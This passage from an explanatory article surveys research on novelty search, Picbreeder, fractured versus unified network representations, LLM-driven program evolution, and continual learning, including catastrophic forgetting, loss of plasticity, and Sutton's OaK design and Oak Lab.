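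Novelty search can fail when the space to explore is too open. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could do something new by wandering off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and goal-directed search in 2. The definition of behaviour also matters. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in different parts of the maze counted as the same, and the success rate fell to 11 in 40. A coarse description did much less harm as long as it kept distant places apart. Even when the search recorded only which quarter of the maze a robot ended in, it solved the maze consistently.

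Novelty search drops the fixed objective but, as Lehman and Stanley say, it explicitly maximises novelty. They check each robot against the goal only to know when to stop. A companion paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), suggests that fixed objectives may limit what machine learning as a whole can achieve. The maze results can't support such a broad claim, partly because both methods compared used evolution and neither used gradients.

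### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder was a website, open from 2008 until about 2016, where people bred pictures. It showed a visitor 15 pictures, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and the site produced 15 mutated offspring. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could then breed from it. Some people arrived with a picture in mind, but the site as a whole had no target.

A small neural network generated each picture by taking each pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and returning a colour. The neurons used functions that make regular patterns, such as a sine wave, which repeats, or a bell curve, which is symmetric. If a bell-curve neuron appears early in a network, anything later neurons compute from its output alone will also be symmetric.

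Most such networks produce shapeless blobs, but visitors found butterflies, cars, faces and a fairly good skull. The skull took 74 generations. Woolley (2012) reports in *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors*, a dissertation that Stanley supervised, that its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Woolley then tried to breed six Picbreeder pictures again with the same algorithm, but replaced the human visitor with a score for similarity to the target. He ran the algorithm 20 times for each target and counted a run as a failure if it had not come close enough after 30,000 generations.

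| Target | Generations when people first bred it | Runs that reproduced it | Average generations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – |

Even the successful runs produced clumsy networks. The new crescents had 26 connections on average, against 7 in the original.

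A poor similarity score probably doesn't explain the failures. The score worked well enough for evolution to reproduce the simple pattern in 19 of 20 runs when Woolley supplied the right wiring and left only the weights to be found. Woolley argues that a better score would have made the results worse. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a score that measured likeness more accurately would be more likely to rule them out. The one run that reproduced the eye went through pictures that looked steadily more like it, adding a patch at a time.

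The comparison is less even than it appears in the table, though. Picbreeder's visitors never had to find a skull. If they had bred a teapot instead, that could have become the target. A second Picbreeder might never produce this particular skull, and Woolley accepts that even a person trying to breed it again from scratch would find it virtually impossible. The result favours undirected search when many different discoveries would be welcome, but it is less encouraging when someone needs a specific one, such as a drug for a particular disease.

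Visitors to Picbreeder had also spent their lives looking at faces and animals, so they could spot a promising shape long before it would do well on any simple score. A great deal of human knowledge therefore guided the search, even though it had no fixed objective.

Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a much larger claim in *Open-Endedness Is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They call a system open-ended, for a given observer, if it keeps producing things that the observer can't predict but can learn from. A stream of random digits isn't open-ended because there is nothing in it to learn, and a clock isn't because the observer soon learns to predict it. They argue that a superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, since it would need to keep making discoveries that are new to us and that we can understand. But they expect to build such a system on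 top of large pretrained models, so they want to add open-ended search to gradient training, not replace it. Their argument is also about superhuman intelligence, and it may not extend to general intelligence, since most people never make a discovery that is new to humanity and we don't usually doubt that they are generally intelligent.

### Two networks and one skull

Gradient descent can reproduce the skull that evolution failed to reproduce. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the wiring of the bred skull network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a network with the same layers random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel. The resulting picture looks exactly the same as the original. All three of their training runs on the original, irregular wiring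 got stuck. So not every method that aims at a known target fails as Woolley's did. Kumar and colleagues, who include Stanley and Lehman, were more interested in how the two methods differ in the internal structure they produce.

These networks are unusually easy to inspect because each neuron's response depends only on which pixel the network is working on, so one can draw its responses across the whole picture as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape of the skull and to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. It contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the patterns are a patchwork of irregular shapes, and the two sides don't match until the final output.

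Kumar and colleagues describe the trained network as having a fractured entangled representation (FER), in which a single concept is split into separate pieces and unrelated concepts are mixed together. The opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), which holds each concept once and lets it vary independently of the others. The difference resembles that between two programs that print the same invoices. One calculates sales tax in a single place. In the other, a programmer has pasted the calculation into twelve places and mixed some of the copies with the code for the delivery charge. If the tax rate changes, the second program will print wrong invoices unless the programmer corrects every copy without disturbing the delivery charge.

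Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time in the skull networks. In the bred network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes an eye wink, and the picture remains a skull. In the trained network, varying a weight smears and distorts the picture. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the bred apple network swings the stem from side to side, whereas a weight that changes the size of the trained apple also alters its stem. The examples in the paper show both kinds of network at their best, and Kumar and colleagues published the complete set so that others could check the selection.

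Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network only looks disorderly because each concept is spread across several neurons. They recombined the neurons in each layer along the directions in which their responses varied most. The patterns became slightly more orderly, but remained much less orderly than those in the bred network. Changing several weights at once in random directions also distorted the trained skull but left the bred one recognisable. Networks built from a standard neuron function were fractured as well, so the unusual functions were not the cause.

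Much of the difference comes from the skull's history. Symmetry appeared in its ancestry by about the 36th generation, well before the skull itself, and later generations inherited it. Gradient descent optimised directly for the finished picture and built the left and right sides separately. Kumar and colleagues worry that large AI models similarly build separate mechanisms for the same idea. If a model has one mechanism for arithmetic in physics and another for arithmetic in calculus, learning a better method for one will not improve the other.

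### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues limit their claim in several ways. Their experiment is in a toy domain, and they use "conventional SGD" to mean gradient descent on a fixed network with a single target. They say that gradient descent used differently, for example to seek novelty, might produce much less fracture. They also expect fracture when evolution has a fixed target, and cite the bloated networks from Woolley's experiments as a hint of it. They don't know how much of the bred network's order comes from having no goal, and how much from NEAT starting with small networks.

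The training data also make the comparison hard to interpret. The trained network had only one picture to learn from, a skull with its mouth in one position. That picture does not show that a mouth can move separately from an eye, so a great many internal arrangements fit it equally well. The bred network's ancestors were constantly mutating. If a network's mutations usually ruined the picture, visitors would have had little to choose from, so networks whose mutations changed the picture without ruining it would have left more descendants. Selection therefore favoured networks that respond well to small changes in their weights, which the sliding test measures but gradient descent on a single picture does not reward.

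A fairer test would train a network on many different skulls. Kumar and colleagues suggest this and concede that, with enough examples, a network might learn a single representation of symmetry. It might instead just accumulate more patches.

Language models do learn from varied data, and the evidence about them is mixed. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers but gave the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 got both right. Its counting may have become unified, or it may only have had enough separate tricks to cover both cases. We can't tell which from the answers. A wrong answer isn't proof of fracture either. GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed when given a sentence instead, perhaps because it was also keeping the sentence grammatical. Kumar and colleagues count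 that interference as a sign of entanglement, but one could also describe it as a strong tendency to write good English.

A follow-up study, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), cites evidence for and against unified representations in language models. Researchers have found that the models represent counting, colours and the days of the week in regular geometric arrangements, which look unified. But GPT-5's score for following instructions fell by 18.3% when researchers changed prompts without altering their meaning. The study suggests that models' representations may be close to unified where training data are plentiful and fractured where data are scarce. That would be a problem for research at the edge of knowledge, where data are scarce by definition, but nobody yet has a good way to measure fracture in a large model.

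### Replacing the visitors with AI

If Picbreeder worked because of human taste, open-ended search will be hard to automate. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of the site in which vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, replace the visitors. The researchers ran ten agents in parallel, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by default. In each session, an agent started from a published picture or from scratch, chose parents over 20 generations, and published one result to a shared archive. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions, with six repeats. For comparison, the researchers had 9,758 pictures from the original site.

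They measured how well an archive covered the names of 1,824 everyday objects, how varied its pictures looked, and how varied they were in meaning, judging the last by captions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. Higher is better in every column:

| Who chose the pictures | Match to everyday objects | Visual variety | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Nobody (all choices random) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
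| Agents, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Agents, 25% random actions | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Agents with no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Agents remembering 10 turns | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Agents with 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 |
| Agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

By default, agents could see the current pictures and their own previous turn. They produced recognisable objects, but their archive was barely more varied than one built at random, because they kept publishing small variations on a few favourites. Replacing a quarter of their breeding decisions with random ones helped, but replacing all of them lowered the match to everyday objects to 0.082.

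Agents with no memory of earlier turns published duplicates, and letting them see one earlier turn largely prevented this. But agents that could see ten earlier turns kept returning to the same ideas, and in several runs they filled the archive with soda cans seen from above. Variety recovered when agents could see their whole session, though this may be because they were also instructed to publish something new.

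Personalities were short descriptions added to an agent's instructions, such as a liking for the texture of overlapping feathers. With ten personalities, each agent kept to its own part of the archive. One agent, told to search for the red of terracotta, published a large set of nearly identical red squares. With 1,000 personalities, an agent rarely found a picture to its own taste and had to start from someone else's. Variety of meaning then slightly exceeded the human figure.

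That last number overstates how well the agents did. Between 10% and 20% of the pictures in those archives were noisy, unrecognisable patterns, which Earle and colleagues compare to adversarial images that make a model detect something that isn't there. The captions for such patterns can be very varied even though a person would see only noise. This is a small example of Goodhart's law affecting a measure of open-endedness. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushroom-like shapes.

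Earle and colleagues describe the system as having no explicit global objective, but the agents' instructions were to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". This goal is much looser than reproducing one skull, because thousands of things satisfy it and an agent can give up on a bird when the picture starts to look like a car. Still, it may have helped the agents score well on recognisable objects.

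One agent-bred picture happened to resemble a skull, so Earle and colleagues repeated the test of changing single weights. The picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly remained a skull, unlike the one from gradient descent. But no single weight neatly controlled the mouth or an eye, as some did in the human-bred network, so the agent-bred network's structure was somewhere between the other two. One rather crude skull is weak evidence. Both bred networks also grew gradually under NEAT, while the trained network had fixed wiring from the start, so gradual growth might explain the smoothness without open-ended choice. Separating the two explanations would take a skull that NEAT had evolved towards a fixed target, but Woolley's 20 attempts produced none.

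### Training a network to be tidier inside

Sheppard and colleagues, again including Stanley and Lehman, went back to gradient descent and changed the loss. They added a second network, which they call a unified factored organiser. It is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. A regular pattern such as a smooth wave survives the squeeze because a few numbers are enough to describe it, but a patch of static doesn't. The organiser's input is the activity inside the main network, and its reconstruction error becomes part of the main network's loss:

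total loss = error on the task + λ × reconstruction error

For example, imagine two networks that produce the same butterfly with a task error of 0.01. One has regular neurons, which the organiser reconstructs with an error of 0.2, and the other has irregular ones, with an error of 0.8. An ordinary loss would be the same for both. If λ is 0.1, their total losses are 0.03 and 0.09, so gradient descent now favours the network with regular neurons.

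The method rescales each neuron's activity before passing it to the organiser, so that the main network can't appear tidy just by making all its activity tiny. The organiser could also make the method less effective by learning to reconstruct irregular patterns, so it trains only on the part of the activity that it already reconstructs best, which in one experiment was the best quarter. λ starts at zero and rises gradually, so that the main network can begin to learn its task before it is pushed towards tidiness.

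On the Picbreeder butterfly, ordinary training again gave irregular, lopsided neuron patterns. With an organiser, the successful networks had more symmetric patterns, and some neurons picked out the butterfly's main shape. Sheppard and colleagues say the results were not always consistent and depended on the random starting weights. Both networks they present reproduced the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. One of them had many redundant copies of similar patterns, so it is regular but hardly unified in the sense of holding each concept once.

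Sheppard and colleagues got clearer evidence from arithmetic. In division modulo 97, numbers wrap around after 96, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. Such a network typically memorises the training half quickly, gets nearly everything else wrong for a long time, and then fairly suddenly learns to solve the whole set. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". They usually speed it up with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

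With weight decay alone, the typical network took 98,000 steps to get 99% of the unseen problems right. Adding the fastest version of the organiser reduced this to 8,000, while three other versions took 13,000, 31,000 and 48,000. Without weight decay the gap was wider. The typical network took 1,255,000 steps without the organiser and 11,000 with the fastest version, although two of the eight runs with that version never generalised.

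Some of this speed came without a learned sense of regularity. In two of the four versions, an organiser with fixed random weights cut the time to 33,000 or 41,000 steps, so forcing activity through a narrow bottleneck helps by itself. The step count also leaves out the computation needed to run and train a second network at every step. Finally, Sheppard and colleagues adjusted the organisers by trial and error but didn't tune the baseline for speed. They chose a strength of weight decay that reliably gave generalisation after about 100,000 steps. A better-tuned baseline might narrow the gap.

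The fastest version is also the hardest to scale, because it needs a separate input for every problem the network could be given. That is manageable for 9,312 divisions but not for English. The versions that use a whole layer's response to one problem at a time avoid this, but they took 13,000 and 31,000 steps.

### What remains of the case against objectives

Kumar and colleagues had suggested that the bred networks were orderly because people found them through an open-ended search. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that this seemed to rule out conventional gradient descent, and they present the organiser as a way to keep gradient descent and get similar benefits. Each training step still adjusts the main network to reduce a single number. Part of that number changes as the organiser learns, somewhat as novelty scores change when the archive grows, but the training is still optimisation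 in the ordinary sense.

A narrower criticism survives, which is that a loss that scores only a network's outputs can't distinguish the tidy skull network from the fractured one, because both score perfectly. This is a reason to add something to the loss or vary the training data, but not in itself a reason to give up gradients. Organisers are only a partial answer so far, since the butterfly results rest mainly on how the neurons look, and nobody knows whether the method would help a large language model. But it no longer seems that a network must be bred without a goal to have an orderly interior.

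This doesn't affect the argument from novelty search. The organiser needed a finished butterfly to train on, which somebody had to find first. When the steps towards a discovery don't resemble the discovery, a tidier network trained on the wrong score will still reach a dead end.

### Evolving programs with language models

Researchers now use evolutionary search on real problems, and language models carry out much of it. Earle and colleagues note that these models now choose promising candidates, judge whether candidates differ in interesting ways, and write new versions of a text or program. Programs used to be hard to evolve because random changes usually break them, but a language model can suggest changes that a programmer might make.

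AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is the best-known example. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a program that runs each candidate and returns one or more scores. Language models take earlier candidates and their scores as input and propose edits. The system keeps programs for both quality and variety, so a mediocre program with an unusual idea can still lead to a better one. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

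ShinkaEvolve, released by Sakana AI later the same year, works in much the same way but is designed to need fewer trials. It rejects proposed programs that are too similar to existing ones before testing them, and it relies more on whichever language models have recently produced the most useful suggestions. After about 150 trials, it beat the best known result on a standard puzzle, which is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii.

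Both systems preserve stepping stones, but they still need a score. A search for novelty alone would value a program that gives wrong answers in an original way as much as a faster way to multiply matrices. The score works here because a computer can check a multiplication or measure a circle. The score might still be deceptive, but this matters less because the collection preserves candidates that a purely goal-directed search would have discarded. The language models that propose the edits got their skill from gradient descent.

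Many things people look for, such as interesting pictures or fruitful scientific questions, have no evaluator of this kind, because nobody can write a program that scores them correctly. A system can use a language model to judge them instead, and some researchers already use models to pick out tasks that seem interesting and new. The agents on the rebuilt Picbreeder had to rely on that kind of judgement. Without random choices or many invented personalities to vary their selections, they tended to settle on a few shapes and keep publishing them.

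## Experiments on learning one thing after another

The agents on the rebuilt Picbreeder could not change the weights of the model behind them, so the model was unchanged after 2,000 sessions. Nearly all language models are frozen in this way once they are in use. Critics say developers have little choice, because gradient descent damages a network when it goes on for too long or moves to new material. This is the easiest criticism of optimisation to test. Ibias's proof that forgetting is unavoidable does not hold, but networks might still forget badly in practice.

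### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network sums that included a one, such as 1 + 7, and then sums that included a two. The network forgot the first set almost as soon as it began to learn the second. Researchers now call this catastrophic forgetting.

Loss of plasticity is a different failure, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. A pianist who still plays well but can't learn the violin, however long she practises, has lost plasticity, whereas one who takes up the violin and can then no longer play the piano has forgotten. A system that learns throughout its life has to avoid both failures, which is difficult because the surest way to keep old skills is to stop changing, and that also prevents it from learning new ones.

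In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), including Sutton, trained networks on a very long series of small tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. It went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and was then tested on 200 new ones. It then moved on to another pair, such as stop signs and school buses, keeping all its weights except those leading into its two outputs. The pictures came from 1,000 ImageNet categories, which allow about half a million pairs, so the tasks did not run out or become harder. Nobody tested the network on earlier pairs, so forgetting them could not lower its score.

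On early tasks, networks got up to 88% of the test pictures right. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported a fall from 89% to 77%. Guessing would score 50%, so the networks were still learning, but their hidden layers no longer helped much.

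A simulated ant did worse. It learned to walk by reinforcement learning, with a reward for moving forwards, and improved for about 3 million steps. Its performance then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every trial, even though its surroundings had not changed. In both kinds of network, many neurons had become dormant, and the rest had become very similar to one another.

### Continual backpropagation

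Dohare and colleagues' remedy is to keep replacing the neurons that do the least. Their method, continual backpropagation, gives each neuron a running score for usefulness:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A neuron with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 2 and −1 contributes 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5 to the last part. If its output were 0.01, it would contribute 0.03, and its score would fall towards that level. While ordinary gradient descent continues, the method occasionally picks the lowest-scoring neuron in a layer and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new neuron doesn't disturb what the network already does. This also gives the neuron a score of zero, so the method waits a fixed number of updates before it can replace that neuron again, which gives the neuron time to become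 useful. In one experiment, the method replaced about one neuron in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

With this change, networks kept learning new pairs of pictures throughout the experiment's 5,000 tasks. The change adds a small element of evolution, with random variation and a rule for which neurons to keep, but gradient descent still does nearly all of the learning. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent alone is "not enough" and that lasting learning needs a random component.

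Their own results only partly support this conclusion. On the picture pairs, adding a penalty for large weights to the loss, a much simpler change, also worked for at least 5,000 tasks. That is ordinary optimisation with a slightly different objective. The penalty also kept the ant from collapsing, but it made the weights so small that the ant could not settle into a good way of walking. In a third experiment, a network learned 100 categories of picture, five more at a time. Although it already had such a penalty, it ended up 5% less accurate than a network retrained from scratch, and continual backpropagation closed the gap. So random replacement adds something beyond the penalty, though how much depends on the problem.

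### Whether language models lose plasticity

These networks were tiny by current standards. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same decline in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, then repeated the cycle with new text. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

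At first, most of the models got better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because the other languages helped. Eventually every model got worse. The two smallest declined from the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. From these turning points, the researchers fitted a rule for when the decline begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

T is the number of language blocks a model can train on before the decline starts, and P is its number of weights. The exponent is below 1, so doubling the number of weights multiplies T by only about 1.8. The rule gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with a billion weights, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with seven billion. The decline also appeared in three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt switches between languages can't be the whole cause.

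The answer to the title's question is therefore no, but the loss is far milder than in the picture experiment. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call it a relatively small effect, which differences between the languages could easily hide. The largest model's gain from training on other languages was also only a little over 1.5%. The turning points don't show how steep the decline would be in a model a thousand times larger. None of the suspected causes, such as dormant neurons or growing weights, matched the decline in every model.

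### Protecting old weights and rehearsing old data

Forgetting has proved a more pressing problem for language models, and researchers have worked on it for much longer. A well-known remedy is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. It lets a network change on a new task but makes it costly to move the weights that mattered for the old one:

loss = error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

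Here wᵢ* is the value that weight i had after the old task, and Fᵢ measures how strongly the old answers depend on that weight. A larger λ protects the old task more.

The earlier network with two weights, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows how this works. Learning to answer 3 to the input (1, 1) moved its weights from (2, 0) to (2.5, 0.5), which spoiled its old answer of 2 to the input (1, 0). On the old input, the output depends on w₁ but not on w₂, so F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. The new loss is

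(w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 2)²

This is zero only at (2, 1), where both answers are right, and gradient descent now ends there. But the two tasks now depend on both weights, so if a third task requires an answer of 3 to (0, 1), no pair of weights can satisfy all three. A large network can fit far more tasks, though each new one still leaves fewer weights free to change.

Rehearsal with old examples doesn't need such a measure of importance. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes rehearsal as popular and effective, but the more a model has learned, the more it has to rehearse. This becomes harder when a model has been through several rounds of training that each taught it something worth keeping.

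### Learning from one's own answers

How much a language model forgets depends heavily on how it is trained. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one new task at a time and then tested them on other tasks, including mathematics and refusing harmful requests. In supervised training, the model imitated correct answers written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and got a reward of 1 for each correct one. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for Llama models with about eight billion weights and Qwen models with about seven billion.

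| Model and new task | Supervised, new task | Supervised, other tasks | Reinforcement, new task | Reinforcement, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama, arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen, following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
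| Qwen, arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Smaller steps made supervised training less destructive, but the model then learned the new task less well, even with more passes through the data.

Chen and colleagues trace the difference to whether the model learns from its own answers or someone else's. Supervised training raises the probability of someone else's answer, however unlikely the model found it, whereas reinforcement learning only strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives. They ruled out two other explanations. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference in most cases, and so did switching to a simpler reinforcement-learning method. The model also forgot little or nothing under supervised training when it wrote a fresh set of answers before each pass and studied the correct ones. Using only answers it had written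 before training began was not enough to achieve this.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar result and proposed a more precise rule. They found that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers on the new task move from those it would have given before. They measured this by KL divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities. In a small experiment, a network that had learned to recognise digits and clothes was trained to show whether a digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same kind, so it could correctly call a 4 a "2". The network forgot more about clothes when supervised training made it copy an arbitrary choice of correct answer than when reinforcement learning left it free to keep the correct answers it already favoured.

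Shenfeld and colleagues then used supervised training on the correct labels that were closest to the network's existing answers. This produced less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Staying close to the old model therefore helps preserve old skills, whether or not the training uses reward. This relationship is weaker in language models than in the small network, and Chen and colleagues found that it did not always hold in their experiments.

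*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on science questions and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal workings but learned the new task more slowly. Most of these studies stop after one new task, but a lifetime contains many. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models by reinforcement learning on one task after another and found little forgetting, but forgetting returned when supervised training replaced reinforcement learning. However, *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) cites a later study in which models trained by reinforcement learning forgot severely over a sequence of tasks. It is too early to say which result is typical.

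### Changing only a few weights

Another way to reduce forgetting is to store new facts where they can do little harm. Lin and colleagues replaced part of one layer of a language model with a memory of a million slots, each holding trainable weights. For every token, the model looks up only a few dozen to a hundred or so of them. Some slots are useful for almost any text, perhaps because they help with grammar, so changing those would still cause damage. The method therefore updates only the slots that the new material uses often and ordinary text uses rarely:

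score = (slot's share of the lookups) × log(1,001 / (ordinary batches that used it + 1))

The researchers had recorded which slots the model used on 1,000 batches of ordinary text. A slot that receives 10% of the lookups but was used in 900 of those batches scores about 0.01. A slot that receives only 1% of the lookups but was used in a single batch scores about 0.06, so the method updates it first.

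They then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and tested it on a separate set of general questions. When training could change all the weights, the model's score on those questions fell by 89%. It fell by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, and by 11% when training changed only the chosen memory slots. The model with memory learned at least as many of the new facts as the others. The model was fairly small, with 1.3 billion weights, and remembering trivia is easier to separate from everything else than a skill such as arguing well. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such memories to models that were already pretrained and again found little forgetting.

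Gradient descent still makes every change here. *Nested Learning* (2025) goes further and describes a whole model as a set of optimisation problems, some inside others, each with its own stream of information. Its system, HOPE, learns its own rule for updating itself and has a range of memories instead of just short-term and long-term ones. The paper reports promising results in continual learning. If designs like this succeed, they will have solved the problem by adding more optimisation.

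### Notes in place of new weights

Perhaps a model can keep learning without changing its weights. A frozen model can keep the full record of its work in its context, write notes to use later, or store short memories and retrieve the relevant ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests leading models with all three methods. The question is whether written records can replace a skill or only help with things the model could already do.

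Lenton and colleagues tested this with ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to work out from examples how one coloured grid turns into another. Over 200 rounds, they gave a model 25 puzzles eight times each, always with a new grid so that it could not reuse an old answer. The model received one penalty point for each example it asked for, one for each wrong answer and 16 for a failure. The researchers then froze the whole system and tested it on new grids for the same puzzles and on 100 puzzles it had never seen. They compared its penalties with those of the same system with its memory wiped before every grid. For example, if the system received 60 points and the wiped version received 80, that would be a 25% reduction.

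| What the small model Qwen3.5-9B kept | Saved on familiar puzzles | Saved on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Every example it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A program for each puzzle | 65% | 3% |
| Changed weights | 57% | 29% |

Records worked very well for remembering particular puzzles if they held the right information, but only changing the model's weights made it measurably better at puzzles it hadn't seen.

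Some notes failed because the model didn't see them when it needed them. A stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but the software around it showed the model only six notes at a time and chose them before knowing which puzzle was next. The model saw the right rule on 40 of 154 occasions. When instructed to write, check and store a program for each puzzle, it saved 74% on familiar puzzles. With the same instructions, GPT-6 Luna saved between 62% and 72% across three different sets of software. None of these systems saved a measurable amount on new puzzles.

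However, the comparison favours the changed weights, because the small model learned by imitating GLM-5.3 Flash, which had expert advice to read, and the researchers' attempts to train it without a stronger teacher failed. Part of what it learned was how to use the software. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles with the software and 31 without it. Afterwards, it solved between 47 and 52, so it had also become better at the puzzles themselves. Larger models may write more useful notes, and Lenton and colleagues leave open how well notes work outside grid puzzles. Still, the result fits ordinary experience, in which a junior doctor can look up a dose but can't become good at diagnosis just by taking more notes.

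### The big world and the OaK design

Sutton thinks that a system has to keep learning throughout its life, and Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a similar complaint about frozen models. Sutton's reason is what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big-world hypothesis, which is that the world is too large for any model to learn everything in advance (BetaKit, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). In a lecture at MIT, Sutton pointed out that the world includes other people, whose minds are as complex as one's own (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). An agent can therefore have only a rough picture of the world, and has to keep revising that picture as its circumstances change.

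A postman who can remember the streets of only one district does better to replace them when he moves to another than to keep a rough average of the whole country. This is a good reason to want a system that keeps learning, but it doesn't settle where the learning should be stored, since the postman could also consult a map. The ARC results suggest that looking things up works better for facts about familiar situations than for the skill of handling new ones.

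Sutton's proposed design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary of an earlier talk, describes five steps, which a baby with a rattle can illustrate. First, the baby picks out a feature of her experience, the sound of the rattle. Second, she sets herself the subtask of hearing it again. Third, she learns by trial and error to take hold of the rattle and shake it until it sounds. Reinforcement-learning researchers call a skill like this an option. Fourth, she learns a model of the skill, which predicts what will happen if she uses it, perhaps that her father will look round. Fifth, she can use the model to plan, and shake the rattle when she wants his attention.

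The steps then repeat. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, features that help with planning become the basis for more abstract ones, and only computing power limits this process. "Father is looking" might be the next feature, with its own subtask and skills. The blogger galtay's summary of the talk adds that the system tracks how useful everything is and selects what to keep. All parts of OaK learn continually, and each weight has its own step size, which the system also learns.

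OaK creates its own subtasks, but they serve a reward. Sutton still holds to his reward hypothesis, so he is not proposing to give up optimisation. He rejects the separate training phase and the reliance on human data that comes with it. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* summarises his view as a prediction that agents will one day learn on the fly, as animals do, and make today's approach to language models obsolete. Sutton's textbook, in a passage that Abel and colleagues quote in their paper on the three dogmas, says that an agent can always try to increase its reward without ever reaching a maximum.

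### Oak Lab

Later in 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need "fundamentally new ideas", in a statement quoted by The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. The lab's long-term aim is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. The agent is meant to learn from each experience as it comes, without storing or replaying data, which rules out rehearsal.

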